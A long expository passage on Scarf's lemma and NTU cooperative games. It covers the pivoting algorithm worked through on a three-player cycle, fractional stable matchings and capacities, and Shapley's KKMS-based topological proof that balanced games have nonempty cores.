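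An ordinal basis on the path that is not also feasible has two lines, one to the feasible basis from which the path reaches it and one to the feasible basis given by the simplex pivot. A feasible basis on the path that is not also ordinal has two lines as well, unless it is the starting basis, because its $n-1$ columns other than column 1 can be completed to an ordinal basis in exactly two ways. The starting basis $\{1, \dots, n\}$ has one line because columns $2, \dots, n$ have only one completion. A set that is both feasible and ordinal also has one line, because one of the two moves from it would lead to the set itself.

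The path leaves the start by its only line and each later point by the line it did not arrive on. Returning to an earlier point would require a third line there, or a second line at the start, so the path never repeats a point. There are finitely many sets of $n$ columns, so it must stop. It can stop only at a point with a single line, and every such point other than the start is a solution.

The same graph shows that the number of solutions is odd. In any finite graph, the number of points with an odd number of lines is even, and here these points are the start and the solutions. Aharoni and Fleiner (2001), in *On a lemma of Scarf*, note this stronger conclusion, which requires that there be no ties. In the three-player cycle, checking the possible sets shows that there is exactly one solution. For a related theorem of Scarf's about orderings of a finite set, *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer,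 and Nash in Lean* (2026) gives a parity proof in Lean, a proof assistant that checks proofs mechanically. The proof is stated in terms of rooms and doors, where an inner door joins two rooms and an outer door opens into one.

### Why ties must be removed

Every step of this argument depends on each pivot having only one possible result. Ties can spoil this in both matrices.

In $B$, a tie occurs when two weights reach zero together. If $b$ were $(1,1,1)$ in the cycle, $\{2\}$ and $\{3\}$ would both start with weight 1. Raising the weight of $\{2,3\}$ would bring both to zero together, and either could leave the basis. The other would stay with weight zero, and the next simplex pivot could exchange columns without changing any weight. A point of the graph can then have more than two lines, so the proof no longer excludes a return to an earlier point. In the cycle, both choices lead to the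 three pairs, but we cannot assume this in general.

If two entries in a row of $C$ are equal, the row's minimum can occur in two columns. The columns then no longer match the rows one to one, and the ordinal pivot rule does not identify a single column. The entries for single players in the first row are therefore 20 and 21 rather than both 20.

Small changes to $b$ and $C$ remove these ties, and any solution of the altered problem also solves the original one. Kintali uses this method, as do Aharoni and Fleiner. If the change to $b$ is small enough, every set of columns that is feasible afterwards was already feasible before. The change to $C$ separates equal entries and keeps the order of unequal ones, so every ordinal basis of the new matrix also satisfies the original condition.

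Kintali requires that no set of fewer than $n$ columns of $B$ can produce $b$. The vector $b = (1,1,1+\delta)$ does not satisfy this condition, because the two columns $\{1,2\}$, with weight 1, and $\{3\}$, with weight $1+\delta$, solve the equations. However, the algorithm does not pass through that solution and meets no tie. The vector $(1, 1+\delta, 1+2\delta)$ satisfies the condition and produces the same sequence of bases, but the formulas for the weights are slightly longer.

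### The three-player cycle step by step

The table shows the two bases at the start and after each round.

| | Feasible basis, with weights | Ordinal basis | Row minima |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | $\{1\}$: $1$; $\{2\}$: $1$; $\{3\}$: $1+\delta$ | $\{2\}, \{3\}, \{2,3\}$ | $(10, 0, 0)$ |
| Round 1 | $\{1\}$: $1$; $\{3\}$: $\delta$; $\{2,3\}$: $1$ | $\{3\}, \{2,3\}, \{3,1\}$ | $(1, 2, 0)$ |
| Round 2 | $\{1\}$: $1-\delta$; $\{2,3\}$: $1$; $\{3,1\}$: $\delta$ | $\{1,2\}, \{2,3\}, \{3,1\}$ | $(1, 1, 1)$ |
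| Round 3 | $\{1,2\}$: $\tfrac{1-\delta}{2}$; $\{2,3\}$: $\tfrac{1+\delta}{2}$; $\{3,1\}$: $\tfrac{1+\delta}{2}$ | $\{1,2\}, \{2,3\}, \{3,1\}$ | $(1, 1, 1)$ |

The pair $\{2,3\}$ is in the first ordinal basis because, of the three pairs, it has the highest entry in row 1.

**Round 1.** The pair $\{2,3\}$ enters the feasible basis. As its weight rises, the weights of $\{2\}$ and $\{3\}$ fall by the same amount to keep the totals of players 2 and 3 unchanged. The weight of $\{2\}$ starts at 1 and that of $\{3\}$ at $1+\delta$, so the weight of $\{2\}$ reaches zero first and $\{2\}$ leaves the basis.

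Next, $\{2\}$ leaves the ordinal basis. It contained the minimum of row 2, which rises from 0 to 2, the entry of $\{2,3\}$ in that row. Because $\{2,3\}$ also contains the minimum of row 1, the entering column must contain the new minimum of row 1. It also needs an entry above 2 in row 2 and above 0 in row 3. The columns $(0,20,20)$ of $\{1\}$ and $(1,10,2)$ of $\{3,1\}$ qualify, and $\{3,1\}$ enters because it has the higher entry in row 1.

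In round 2, the pair $\{3,1\}$ enters the feasible basis, and its rising weight lowers the weights of $\{1\}$ and $\{3\}$. The weight of $\{3\}$ is only $\delta$, so $\{3\}$ leaves almost at once.

Removing $\{3\}$ from the ordinal basis raises the minimum of row 3 from 0 to 1, the entry of $\{2,3\}$. That pair also contains the minimum of row 2, so the entering column must have the lowest entry in row 2 and entries above 1 in rows 1 and 3. The columns $(20,0,21)$ of $\{2\}$ and $(2,1,10)$ of $\{1,2\}$ qualify, and $\{1,2\}$ enters because its entry in row 2 is higher. The ordinal basis now consists of the three pairs.

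**Round 3.** The pair $\{1,2\}$ enters the feasible basis. If its weight rises to $\theta$, the weight of $\{2,3\}$ must fall by $\theta$ to keep player 2's total the same. Player 3 then has $\theta$ less from $\{2,3\}$, so the weight of $\{3,1\}$ must rise by $\theta$. Player 1 now has $\theta$ more from each of her two pairs, so the weight of $\{1\}$ must fall by $2\theta$. It reaches zero at $\theta = (1-\delta)/2$, before $\{2,3\}$ would at $\theta = 1$. Column $\{1\}$ therefore leaves, which makes the two bases the same, and the algorithm stops without another ordinal pivot.

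As $\delta$ shrinks to zero, each weight tends to $1/2$, the balancing weight of the three pairs. The row minima form the vector $(1,1,1)$, which was used earlier to test whether the cycle was balanced. The calculation does not involve the grand coalition, so the lemma gives the same answer whether the joint project pays each player 0.5 or 5. Scarf needs balancedness only when he uses the lemma to find a point in the core.

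### Descent from Lemke and Howson

Scarf's method of following a path between two bases comes from the theory of two-player games. In 1964 Carlton Lemke and Joseph Howson published an algorithm for finding a Nash equilibrium of such a game, which is a pair of strategies that are each a best reply to the other. At an equilibrium, every action either has probability zero or is a best reply. The algorithm begins at an artificial point where this condition holds trivially, drops the condition for one action, and then alternates simplex pivots between two systems of linear inequalities. Each pivot determines the next, and the path ends when the condition holds for that action again.

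In Scarf's algorithm, column 1 plays the role of the dropped action. The main difference is that Scarf replaced one of the two linear systems with the orderings in $C$. Scarf's discussion paper lists a 1965 article by Lemke on equilibrium points and mathematical programming among its references. In the abstract of his later proof, Shapley traces both his own path-following method and Scarf's to Lemke and Howson.

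For TU games, Bondareva's proof used linear programming, where an optimal basis satisfies two sets of linear conditions, one for the original problem and one for its dual. Without transfers, the weights on coalitions still satisfy linear equations, but payoffs can only be compared row by row, so Scarf replaced the dual conditions with the ordinal basis.

Scarf's proof shows that the path ends, but not how soon. Kintali proved that the general problem of finding $J$ from $B$, $b$ and $C$ is PPAD-complete. This makes it as hard as computing Nash equilibria or Brouwer fixed points, and nobody knows an efficient general method for either. Faenza and colleagues point to cases where the path has exponentially many steps although another method finds the same solution quickly.

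### Later uses

Scarf soon applied the method to fixed points. In 1967 he gave a new proof of Brouwer's theorem that every continuous function from a simplex to itself leaves at least one point unmoved. Ivanov (2022), in *Scarf's theorems, simplices, and oriented matroids*, describes that proof as a by-product of the paper on the core. It needs only a dense enough finite set of points, ordered by their coordinates, whereas the usual proof divides the simplex into ever smaller simplices.

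In combinatorics, the lemma's main use is to prove that problems without a stable solution in whole numbers still have one in fractions. Aharoni and Fleiner applied it to hypergraphs. A hypergraph consists of vertices, which here correspond to players, and sets of vertices called hyperedges, which correspond to permitted coalitions. Each vertex ranks the hyperedges that contain it. A matching is a set of hyperedges with no vertex in common, and it is stable if every hyperedge contains a vertex that ranks its hyperedge in the matching at least as high. In a fractional matching, hyperedges have weights that sum to at most 1 at each vertex. It is stable if every hyperedge $e$ contains a vertex at which $e$ and the hyperedges ranked above it have total weight 1.

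The proof that a stable fractional matching always exists applies the lemma with $b = (1, \dots, 1)$, a matrix $B$ that records which vertices belong to each hyperedge, and a matrix $C$ that records the rankings, with high entries for vertices outside a hyperedge. The lemma gives weights such that, for any hyperedge $e$, some row $v$ of $C$ has an entry for $e$ no higher than the entries of the columns with positive weight. The column for $v$ alone has the lowest entry in that row, so its weight is zero, and the hyperedges containing $v$ must have total weight 1. Those with positive weight all rank at least as high as $e$ for $v$, and $e$ itself must contain $v$, because otherwise its entry in row $v$ would be too high. If weights represent shares of time, every coalition has a member who already spends all her time in coalitions she likes at least as much.

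The three-player cycle is one of their first examples. It has no stable matching, but assigning a weight of $1/2$ to each pair is stable. When all hyperedges are pairs, the weights can always be 0, $1/2$ or 1, and the pairs with weight $1/2$ form cycles of the same kind. This gives another proof of Jimmy Tan's theorem that an odd cycle in such a solution means no stable matching exists.

The same paper proves a similar result about partial orders, in which some elements may not be comparable. For any two partial orders on a finite set, there is a group of elements, no two comparable in either order, such that every other element lies below one of the group in at least one order. With more than two orders such a group may not exist, but Aharoni and Fleiner used the lemma to prove a version that gives the elements fractional weights. In 1998 Aharoni and Ron Holzman had already used the lemma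 to prove that certain directed graphs have fractional kernels. A kernel is a set of points with no arrows between them, such that every point outside the set has an arrow to it from a point in the set.

A fractional matching is of little use to someone who needs an actual partner, so applied work usually adds a rounding step. *Core-Stable Kidney Exchange via Altruistic Donors* (2026) rounds a fractional solution from Scarf's lemma to an integral one, using an argument by Thành Nguyen and Rakesh Vohra. Faenza and colleagues list similar methods for markets in which couples look for jobs together or participants have budgets.

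Two-sided markets need no rounding, because a suitable choice of $C$ makes every solution of the lemma a stable matching. Faenza and colleagues proved that the algorithm can find one in polynomial time. Ties are unavoidable because $b$ consists of ones, so the researchers needed either a special tie-breaking rule or a small change to $b$. They also found that in some markets the solutions for any one suitable $C$ include only an exponentially small share of the stable matchings. The algorithm is therefore a poor tool for choosing among stable matchings, for example to find one that treats the two sides more equally.

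Chandrasekaran and colleagues extended the speed result to hypergraphs whose hyperedges are paths leading away from the root of a tree. With their tie-breaking rule, the algorithm needs no more rounds than there are vertices. They could not prove the same for the wider class of network hypergraphs, where a whole-number stable matching also exists. *Finding Integral Stable Matchings is PPAD-Complete* (2026) proves that finding such matchings is hard for unimodular hypergraphs, a class that includes network hypergraphs.

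Pivoting has been faster in practice than these hardness results suggest. In *On the Existence and Complexity of Core-Stable Data Exchanges*, Song, Kulkarni and colleagues (2025) studied organisations that exchange data to train their own machine-learning models. They proved that finding a stable exchange is PPAD-hard, even when only coalitions up to a fixed size can leave. But in simulations of a simple estimation task, the number of pivots their algorithm needed to find an approximately stable exchange grew in proportion to the number of organisations.

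## From Scarf's lemma to a point in the core

Scarf's lemma is about two finite matrices, but a coalition in an NTU game usually has infinitely many payoff vectors to choose from. The proof of Scarf's theorem therefore has two stages. The first applies the lemma to games in which each coalition chooses from a finite list. The second approximates any other game by such games, with longer and longer lists. Each stage produces an unblocked payoff vector that every coalition in some balanced collection can secure. Because the game is balanced, this vector lies in $V(N)$.

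### Games with finite lists

A game is finitely generated if each coalition $S$ has a finite list of payoff vectors for its members, and $V(S)$ consists of the listed vectors and everything below them. In *Fractional solutions for capacitated NTU-games, with applications to stable matchings*, Biró and Fleiner (2016) apply the lemma to such games. Each column of the two matrices stands for one coalition $S$ and one vector $v$ on its list, a pair they think of as a joint activity. As in the three-player cycle, $B$ records who belongs to $S$, and $C$ has $v_i$ for each member $i$ and a number $M$, higher than any payoff in the game, for everyone else. The first $n$ columns are for the single players, and player $i$'s column in $C$ has $a_i$, the most she can get alone, in row $i$ and $2M$ in the other rows. The vector $b$ is $(1, \dots, 1)$.

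The lemma requires $a_i$ to be the lowest entry in row $i$, so the lists must omit any vector that gives a member less than she gets alone. Omitting them does no harm, because no coalition can use such a vector to block an agreement that gives each player $i$ at least $a_i$. *Linear Duality and Its Nonlinear Extension via Topological Covering Theorems* (2026) makes the same reduction in a different proof of Scarf's theorem, where only nonnegative payoffs matter for the core.

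The lemma gives nonnegative weights on the columns that solve $Bx = b$. Let $u_i$ be the lowest entry in row $i$ of $C$ among the columns with positive weight. If there are no ties, the columns with positive weight are exactly those in the lemma's set $J$. If some columns in $J$ have weight zero, leaving them out can only raise the minima, so the lemma's second property still holds.

Each $u_i$ is an actual payoff, not one of the large numbers. The weights of the columns containing player $i$ sum to 1, so some column with positive weight contains her, and its entry in row $i$ is below $M$.

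Every coalition with positive weight can secure $u$. If the column for $S$ and $v$ has positive weight, then $u_i \le v_i$ for every member $i$, because $u_i$ is a minimum over columns that include this one. Since $V(S)$ is comprehensive, it contains $u$.

No coalition can block $u$. For any coalition $S$ and any vector $v$ on its list, the lemma gives a row $i$ in which the corresponding column's entry is at most $u_i$. Player $i$ must belong to $S$, since otherwise the entry would be at least $M$. So $v_i \le u_i$, and player $i$ has no reason to leave for $v$. For a one-player coalition $\{i\}$, the same argument gives $u_i \ge a_i$, so the omitted vectors cannot block $u$ either.

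The equation $Bx = b$ also means that the coalitions with positive weight form a balanced collection, where a coalition's weight is the sum of the weights of its vectors. In a balanced game, $u$ therefore belongs to $V(N)$, and so to the core.

A change to the three-player cycle shows why a coalition may need several columns. Suppose the pair $\{1,2\}$ has a second option that gives each player 1.5. The pair then has two columns in $C$, $(2, 1, M)$ and $(1.5, 1.5, M)$. The new option blocks $(1,1,1)$, the vector that the algorithm found for the original cycle. The only solution now puts weight $1/2$ on the new option and on each of the other two pairs, with $u = (1, 1.5, 1)$. Player 2 gets 1.5 from the new option and 2 from working with player 3, so her minimum is 1.5.

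The grand coalition also needs columns, which it lacked in the earlier calculation for the cycle. If the joint project paid each player 5, the grand coalition would block $(1,1,1)$. With a column for the project, the only solution gives that column weight 1, and $u$ becomes $(5,5,5)$.

### From finite lists to closed sets

Many games are not finitely generated. For example, the two players who pay a bank fee to share their income have a whole line of best payoff vectors. Shapley and Vohra say the central idea of Scarf's proof is to approximate such games by finitely generated ones.

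To simplify the notation, shift each player's utility so that $a_i = 0$. By the boundedness assumption, there is a number $q$ such that if a vector in $V(S)$ gives every member of $S$ at least 0, it gives none of them more than $q$. Let $R(S)$ be the set of these vectors, with one coordinate per member. It is closed, and every coordinate of its vectors is between 0 and $q$.

For each $k = 1, 2, 3, \dots$, we divide this box into cubes with side length at most $1/k$. From every cube that contains a point of $R(S)$, we add one such point to the list of $S$. The list is finite, and each vector in $R(S)$ differs from some listed vector by at most $1/k$ in every coordinate. Together, the lists of all coalitions define the $k$-th approximating game.

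The first stage gives a vector $u^k$ for this game, along with a balanced collection of coalitions that can each secure it. Each component of $u^k$ is at least 0 because no player can block alone, and at most $q$ because each player belongs to a coalition that can secure $u^k$.

There are only finitely many collections of coalitions, so some balanced collection $\mathcal{B}$ occurs for infinitely many $k$. For these $k$, the vectors $u^k$ all lie in one bounded box, so by the Bolzano–Weierstrass theorem some subsequence of them converges to a limit $u$.

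The limit $u$ is feasible for every coalition $S$ in $\mathcal{B}$. Each $u^k$ in the subsequence belongs to $V(S)$, because every vector that $S$ can secure in the approximating game is already in $V(S)$. Since $V(S)$ is closed, it also contains $u$.

To see that no coalition blocks $u$, suppose that some $S$ could secure a vector $y$ with $y_i > u_i$ for all its members. Let $\varepsilon$ be the smallest of these gains. Since $u_i \ge 0$, the members' payoffs in $y$ form a vector in $R(S)$, so the $k$-th list of $S$ has a vector $v$ within $1/k$ of it. Choose $k$ in the subsequence so large that $1/k < \varepsilon/2$ and every $u_i^k$ is within $\varepsilon/2$ of $u_i$. Then

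$$v_i \;\ge\; y_i - \tfrac{1}{k} \;>\; u_i + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2} \;>\; u_i^k \quad \text{for all } i \in S,$$

so $S$ could have blocked $u^k$ with $v$. This contradicts the first stage.

The collection $\mathcal{B}$ is balanced and every coalition in it can secure $u$, so if the original game is balanced, $u$ belongs to $V(N)$. Since no coalition blocks $u$, it is in the core, which proves Scarf's theorem.

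The approximating games need not be balanced. In the cycle with $g = 1$, the grand coalition's list might contain $(0.99, 0.99, 0.99)$ instead of $(1,1,1)$, and the approximating game would then violate Scarf's condition. This is not a problem, because the first stage finds $u^k$ without using balancedness. Kintali describes a proof by Haxell and Wilfong for fractional stable paths that has the same two stages. It uses Scarf's lemma to find solutions with arbitrarily small error, then obtains an exact solution by compactness.

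If $V(S)$ were not closed, the limit might not be feasible. Comprehensiveness ensures that a coalition can secure $u$ whenever $u$ lies below one of its listed vectors. Boundedness keeps the lists finite and all the vectors $u^k$ in the same box.

Shapley and Vohra observe that in a balanced game it is enough to assume that the grand coalition's payoffs are bounded above. A coalition $S$ and the single players outside it form a partition, so if $S$ can secure a vector that gives the outsiders 0, the grand coalition can secure it too. Any upper bound on the grand coalition's payoffs therefore also applies to $S$.

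### The fractional core

Only the last step of the proof requires the game to be balanced. The earlier steps yield a vector in the fractional core, which consists of the payoff vectors that no coalition blocks and that every coalition in some balanced collection can secure. Bludov and Musin state as a theorem that every NTU game has a nonempty fractional core. The fractional core contains the core, because the grand coalition by itself is a balanced collection, and the two are equal when the game is balanced.

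We can also derive this theorem from Scarf's. We enlarge $V(N)$ to include every vector that all the coalitions in some balanced collection can secure. The new game is balanced and still satisfies the standing assumptions, so its core is nonempty. That core is the fractional core of the old game. The enlargement blocks no new vectors, because if the grand coalition can improve on a vector by using some balanced collection, each coalition in the collection can already improve on it alone. *Reducibility Among Fractional Stability Problems* (2009) uses a reduction of this kind to turn a hypergraph whose vertices rank their hyperedges into a balanced NTU game, and computes a fractional stable matching from any point in the game's core.

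In the three-player cycle with $g = 1/2$, the core is empty and $(1,1,1)$ is the only point in the fractional core. The joint project gives the players too little to be useful, and each pair has weight $1/2$. In Danilov's interpretation, every player spends half her time with each of the other two and gets at least 1 in both pairs. Her entry in $(1,1,1)$ is not the average of 1.5 that she would get if payoffs added up over time.

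In a TU game the payoffs do add up, and an example from Bludov and Musin shows how much time-sharing can achieve. Three players lose 10, 15 and 20 if each acts alone. Players 1 and 2 together lose 22, players 1 and 3 lose 28, and players 2 and 3 lose 32. If all three together lose 35, the core contains $(-8, -12, -15)$. If they lose 100, the core is empty, but the fractional core contains $(-9, -13, -19)$, again with weight $1/2$ on each pair, for a total loss of 41. The best partition is either $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3\}$ or $\{2,3\}$ and $\{1\}$, with a total loss of 42. Even if the grand coalition could split into any partition, its total loss would be 1 too high and the core would still be empty.

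### Capacities and unequal contributions

The vector $b$ in the lemma can have entries other than 1. Biró and Fleiner let each player $i$ have her own budget $b_i$ of time or effort, and interpret the weight of a column as the intensity of the corresponding activity. They also let each activity have an upper limit on its intensity. An allocation is stable if every activity below its limit has a member who uses her whole budget on activities she likes at least as much. They prove that a stable allocation always exists.

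The proof treats each activity's limit as an additional player who takes part only in that activity and whose budget equals the limit. The matrices get a new row for this player and a new column for the unused part of the limit. If the activity runs below its limit, the new column has positive weight. The lemma guarantees that some player does not want to expand the activity. This cannot be the additional player, because the new column has the lowest entry in the new row, so it must be one of the real players.

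One of their examples has six people and seven possible pairings. Three of the people, with budgets of 4, 1 and 2, rank one another as the players in the three-player cycle do. Scarf's algorithm finds a solution in which the three pairings among them have intensities $1/2$, $1/2$ and $3/2$, while the other four have whole-number intensities.

Members of a coalition may also have to contribute different amounts. For instance, a quality manager may work fewer hours on a company project than an engineer. Biró and Fleiner replace the 1s in $B$ with the required contributions, and the same existence proof still works.

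### Carrying out a fractional solution

Whether the players can carry out a fractional solution depends on what the weights represent. They may be able to if the weights are shares of a budget that members can spend separately. For example, three firms could each put half their research money into a joint venture with each of the other two, and all three ventures could run in parallel. But the payoffs must be proportional to the money, so this would not work if a venture produced nothing without a full budget.

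The weights are harder to interpret as shares of time if the members of a coalition have to meet. Suppose a fractional solution $u$ fits into a timetable. At any moment, the coalitions at work and the players on their own form a partition, and each part can secure $u$ for its members. The players could then achieve $u$ by keeping to that partition throughout. So if the grand coalition can achieve whatever the players can achieve when divided into a partition, $u$ is already in the core. When the core of such a game is empty, therefore, no fractional solution fits into a timetable.

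Biró and Fleiner give an example of a solution that does fit. Four friends can play bridge and three can play poker, but two of them are needed for both games. Bridge for two thirds of the evening and poker for one third is a fractional solution, and the group can play one game after the other. But playing only bridge or only poker would also be stable.

In the three-player cycle the core is empty, so the half-time schedule cannot fit into the day. The pairs could instead each work a third of the day in turn, but at every moment one pair would want to break the rotation. For example, while players 3 and 1 are working together, players 1 and 2 would both gain by working together instead. The rotation can last only if the players can bind themselves to the whole schedule.

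Weights can also be too small to be practical. Biró and Fleiner describe a family of games with $3n$ players in which the only fractional solution gives some coalitions weight $2^{-n}$. With 30 players, such a coalition would meet for just over two minutes in a 40-hour week.

Jobs, places and partners usually cannot be divided. One remedy is to change the capacities. If every player in the cycle could join two pairs instead of one, all three pairs could operate fully. Doubling all the capacities is always enough when coalitions have at most two members, because there is always a solution whose weights are multiples of $1/2$. *Near-Feasible Solutions to Complex Stable Matching Problems* (2025) describes a search that starts from a fractional solution and looks for capacities close to the original ones at which a whole-number stable matching exists. In the cycle, one extra place for player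 1 is enough. She can then work with both of the others, and player 3, who has only one place and prefers player 1, has no reason to join player 2.

A whole-number solution may exist even when the algorithm returns a fractional one. Biró and Fleiner tested Scarf's algorithm on a hospital market with eight posts, two single doctors and three couples applying jointly. The market has exactly one stable matching, which the main methods used in practice fail to find. When they changed $b$ slightly to break ties, the algorithm assigned one doctor half to each of two hospitals and gave a couple half of the same two posts. With a different, equally small change, it found the stable matching.

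## The topological proof through the KKMS theorem

Scarf's proof replaces every payoff set with a finite list and then lets the lists grow. Shapley's proof, which he first presented at a workshop in 1970, works with the payoff sets directly. It uses the game to cover a simplex with closed sets, one for each coalition, and shows that the sets for some balanced collection of coalitions have a point in common. Mathematicians call this covering result the KKMS theorem, after Knaster, Kuratowski, Mazurkiewicz and Shapley. It extends an older result about labels on a subdivided triangle.

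### Sperner's lemma and the KKM theorem

Suppose we cut a triangle with corners 1, 2 and 3 into small triangles that meet edge to edge, and label every corner of every small triangle 1, 2 or 3. Each main corner must have its own number as its label, and a point on a side must have the number of one of that side's two ends. Points in the interior can have any of the three labels. Emanuel Sperner proved in 1928 that at least one small triangle then has all three labels.

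To see why, we call an edge whose ends are labeled 1 and 2 a door. Along the side from corner 1 to corner 2, the labels begin with 1 and end with 2, so they switch an odd number of times, and each switch is a door. The other two sides have no doors, because each lacks one of the two labels. A small triangle with all three labels has one door, and every other small triangle has two or none. A walk enters the large triangle through a door on its side and leaves each small triangle by the second door, if there is one. The walk cannot return to an earlier triangle, since that would require a third door, so it either ends in a triangle with all three labels or goes back outside. Each walk that goes back outside uses two outer doors. The number of outer doors is odd, so at least one walk ends in a triangle with all three labels.

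The lemma holds in every dimension. For $n$ players, let $\Delta$ be the simplex with corners $1, \dots, n$, and let $\Delta^S$ be the face whose corners are the members of $S$. If, for every $S$, each labeled point of $\Delta^S$ has a label from $S$, then some small cell has all $n$ labels.

In 1929 Bronisław Knaster, Kazimierz Kuratowski and Stefan Mazurkiewicz published a version for closed sets, now called the KKM theorem. Let $C_1, \dots, C_n$ be closed subsets of $\Delta$ such that

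$$\Delta^S \subseteq \bigcup_{i \in S} C_i \quad \text{for every coalition } S.$$

Then some point lies in all $n$ sets. To derive this from Sperner's lemma, cut the simplex into small cells. Label each corner of a cell with an $i$ such that $C_i$ contains the corner and $i$ is a vertex of the smallest face on which the corner lies. By the lemma, some cell has all $n$ labels, so its corners include a point of every $C_i$. As the cells shrink, a subsequence of these complete cells converges to a single point, which belongs to every $C_i$ because the sets are closed.

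The KKM theorem also implies Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. If $f$ is a continuous function from $\Delta$ to itself, let $C_i$ be the set of points at which $f$ does not increase the $i$-th coordinate. At a point of $\Delta^S$, the coordinates in $S$ sum to 1, so $f$ cannot increase all of them, and the sets satisfy the KKM condition. At a point common to all the $C_i$, $f$ increases no coordinate. It decreases none either, because the coordinates still sum to 1, so the point is fixed.

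### Coalitions as labels

Shapley generalized Sperner's lemma by using coalitions as labels. A point on the face $\Delta^T$ may carry only a coalition contained in $T$. The generalized lemma states that the coalitions at the corners of at least one cell form a balanced collection. This condition replaces Sperner's requirement that the cell have all the labels.

The KKMS theorem is the version for closed sets. Suppose each coalition $S$ has a closed subset $C_S$ of $\Delta$, possibly empty, and

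$$\Delta^T \subseteq \bigcup_{S \subseteq T} C_S \quad \text{for every coalition } T.$$

Then there is a balanced collection $\mathcal{B}$ for which

$$\bigcap_{S \in \mathcal{B}} C_S \ne \varnothing.$$

This condition on the faces requires the sets belonging to coalitions within $T$ to cover the face of $T$ on their own. The theorem follows from the lemma by shrinking the cells as before. There are only finitely many collections of coalitions, so one balanced collection appears infinitely often as the cells shrink. If only single-player coalitions have nonempty sets, the only balanced collection available is the one containing every single-player coalition, and Kulpa (2005) notes in *On Shapley KKMS Theorem* that the result is then the KKM theorem.

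Bludov (2025), in *Balanced Sets and Homotopy Invariants of Covers*, derives the theorem by counting how often a map winds around the centre $m^N$ of the simplex. A collection is balanced exactly when $m^N$ lies in the convex hull of the points $m^S$, the centres of its coalitions' faces. Suppose that no point of a triangle lies in all the sets of a balanced collection. We can then send each point continuously to an average of the $m^S$ for the coalitions whose sets contain it or pass very close to it, and this average never equals $m^N$.

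As a point moves once around the boundary, the average circles $m^N$ once. This is because the only labels available on the side between corners 1 and 2 are $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ and $\{1,2\}$, so the average stays on that side, and the same holds on the other sides. If we shrink the point's path to a single point inside the triangle, the loop of averages must also shrink to a point. It cannot do this without crossing $m^N$, which contradicts the assumption. Bludov proves that a cover of the boundary extends to the interior without a balanced intersection exactly when this winding number, or its counterpart in higher dimensions, is zero.

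Bludov and Musin give an example where the winding argument cannot be used. Two friends each have one unit of time, and the only payoff is the height they reach on a hike. The first friend can climb no higher than 0, and the second can reach 1000. Any arrangement that uses both friends' time is limited to height 0, which the second friend blocks, so even the fractional core is empty. In an ordinary NTU game, each friend would have her own payoff, and $(0, 1000)$ would be stable.

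### Shapley's parity argument

Shapley proved the generalized lemma by counting doors, as in the proof for the triangle, where a door was an edge with every label except the last. For coalitions, he singled out player $n$ and called a collection of coalitions subbalanced if they can be weighted so that the weights total exactly 1 for every other player and less than 1 for player $n$. A door is now a facet whose labels form a subbalanced collection, where a facet is a side of a small cell with one corner fewer than the cell.

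Geometrically, a collection is subbalanced if the convex hull of its points $m^S$ meets the segment from $m^N$ to $m^{N \setminus \{n\}}$, the centre of the face opposite corner $n$, somewhere other than at $m^N$. A cell with $n$ corners has $n$ labels, and their points normally span a simplex. If $m^N$ lies inside that simplex, the cell is balanced and the segment leaves the simplex through one facet, so the cell has one door. If $m^N$ lies outside, the segment either misses the simplex or passes through it, so the cell has no doors or two. Balanced cells are therefore the only cells in which a walk can end.

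On the boundary, doors can occur only on the face opposite corner $n$, because the labels of a door must include every player other than $n$, and the labels on any other face leave one of those players out. The labels of a door on that face are a balanced collection for the players $1, \dots, n-1$. Since every walk has two ends, the number of balanced cells for $n$ players plus the number for $n-1$ players is even, so the two numbers are both odd or both even. The same holds for $n-1$ and $n-2$ players, and so on down to a single player, where there is exactly one cell and it is balanced. All the numbers are therefore odd, so none is zero.

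A balanced cell can have two doors instead of one, and a walk could then pass through it without stopping. With three players, the midpoint $m^{\{1,2\}}$, the centre and corner 3 lie on one line, and the segment runs along it. A cell with the labels $\{1\}$, $\{3\}$ and $\{1,2\}$ is balanced, because $\{1,2\}$ and $\{3\}$ form a partition. It has two doors because $\{1,2\}$ by itself already gives players 1 and 2 a total of 1, and two of the cell's edges contain that label.

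Shapley removed such coincidences by giving the members of each coalition slightly unequal positive weights, which moves $m^S$ a little within its face. He chose weights that satisfy only trivial algebraic equations with rational coefficients. In the example, this moves $m^{\{1,2\}}$ off the line. If it moves towards corner 2, the cell stays balanced and has one door. If it moves towards corner 1, the cell is no longer balanced under the new weights and has no doors.

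Small enough changes in the weights cannot make an unbalanced collection balanced, because there are finitely many collections and each unbalanced one is some distance from the centre. So the cell we find by counting is also balanced in the ordinary sense. A cell that is balanced in the ordinary sense may not be counted, as the example shows, and the number of such cells can be even. The count also works for large differences in weight, so the proof covers Billera's π-balanced games too.

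Louis Billera found a mistake in this step. Shapley had claimed that, with weights chosen in this way, no flat surface of dimension $n-2$ contains more than $n-1$ of the relevant points. For three players this would mean that no three points lie on a line, but the points of $\{1\}$, $\{2\}$ and $\{1,2\}$ all lie on one side of the triangle, whatever the weights. A 1973 correction sheet replaces the claim with a narrower one about balanced collections of exactly $n$ coalitions, for which any $n$ of the points, with $m^N$ included among them, are linearly independent. The correction affects only how the segment crosses a cell and leaves the theorem unchanged.

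The argument also gives a way to search for a balanced cell for all $n$ players. The search starts at corner 1, the one balanced cell for player 1 alone, and follows the chain of doors. A balanced cell for the first $k$ players is a door into the simplex of the first $k+1$, so the path moves up a dimension there, though it may come down again later. The path ends at a balanced cell for all $n$ players. Numbering the players differently can lead to a different such cell, but some may be unreachable under any numbering. If corners with the same label completely surround a balanced cell, no path from outside can reach it.

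### From the covering theorem to the core

To apply the theorem, we shift utilities so that each player gets 0 alone, and choose a number $M$ larger than any payoff a player can get in a coalition that gives every member at least 0. The proof then has five steps.

The proof uses a simplex in payoff space, far below the payoffs of interest. Its corner $i$ is the vector with $-nM$ for player $i$ and 0 for everyone else. On the face of a coalition $T$, players outside $T$ have 0, and the members of $T$ have payoffs of 0 or less that sum to $-nM$.

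For each point $p$ of this simplex, let $t(p)$ be the largest $t$ for which some coalition can secure $p + t(1, \dots, 1)$, and let $x(p) = p + t(p)(1, \dots, 1)$. This largest $t$ exists because each $V(S)$ is closed and comprehensive and is not the whole space. No coalition can block $x(p)$, because a coalition that could give all its members more could also secure $p + t(1, \dots, 1)$ for some $t > t(p)$.

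Let $C_S$ be the set of points $p$ labelled $S$, meaning that $S$ can secure $x(p)$. The labels of $p$ are the last coalitions able to secure their payoffs during the climb. Moving $p$ by at most $\varepsilon$ in each coordinate changes $t(p)$ by at most $\varepsilon$, so $x(p)$ depends continuously on $p$ and the sets $C_S$ are closed.

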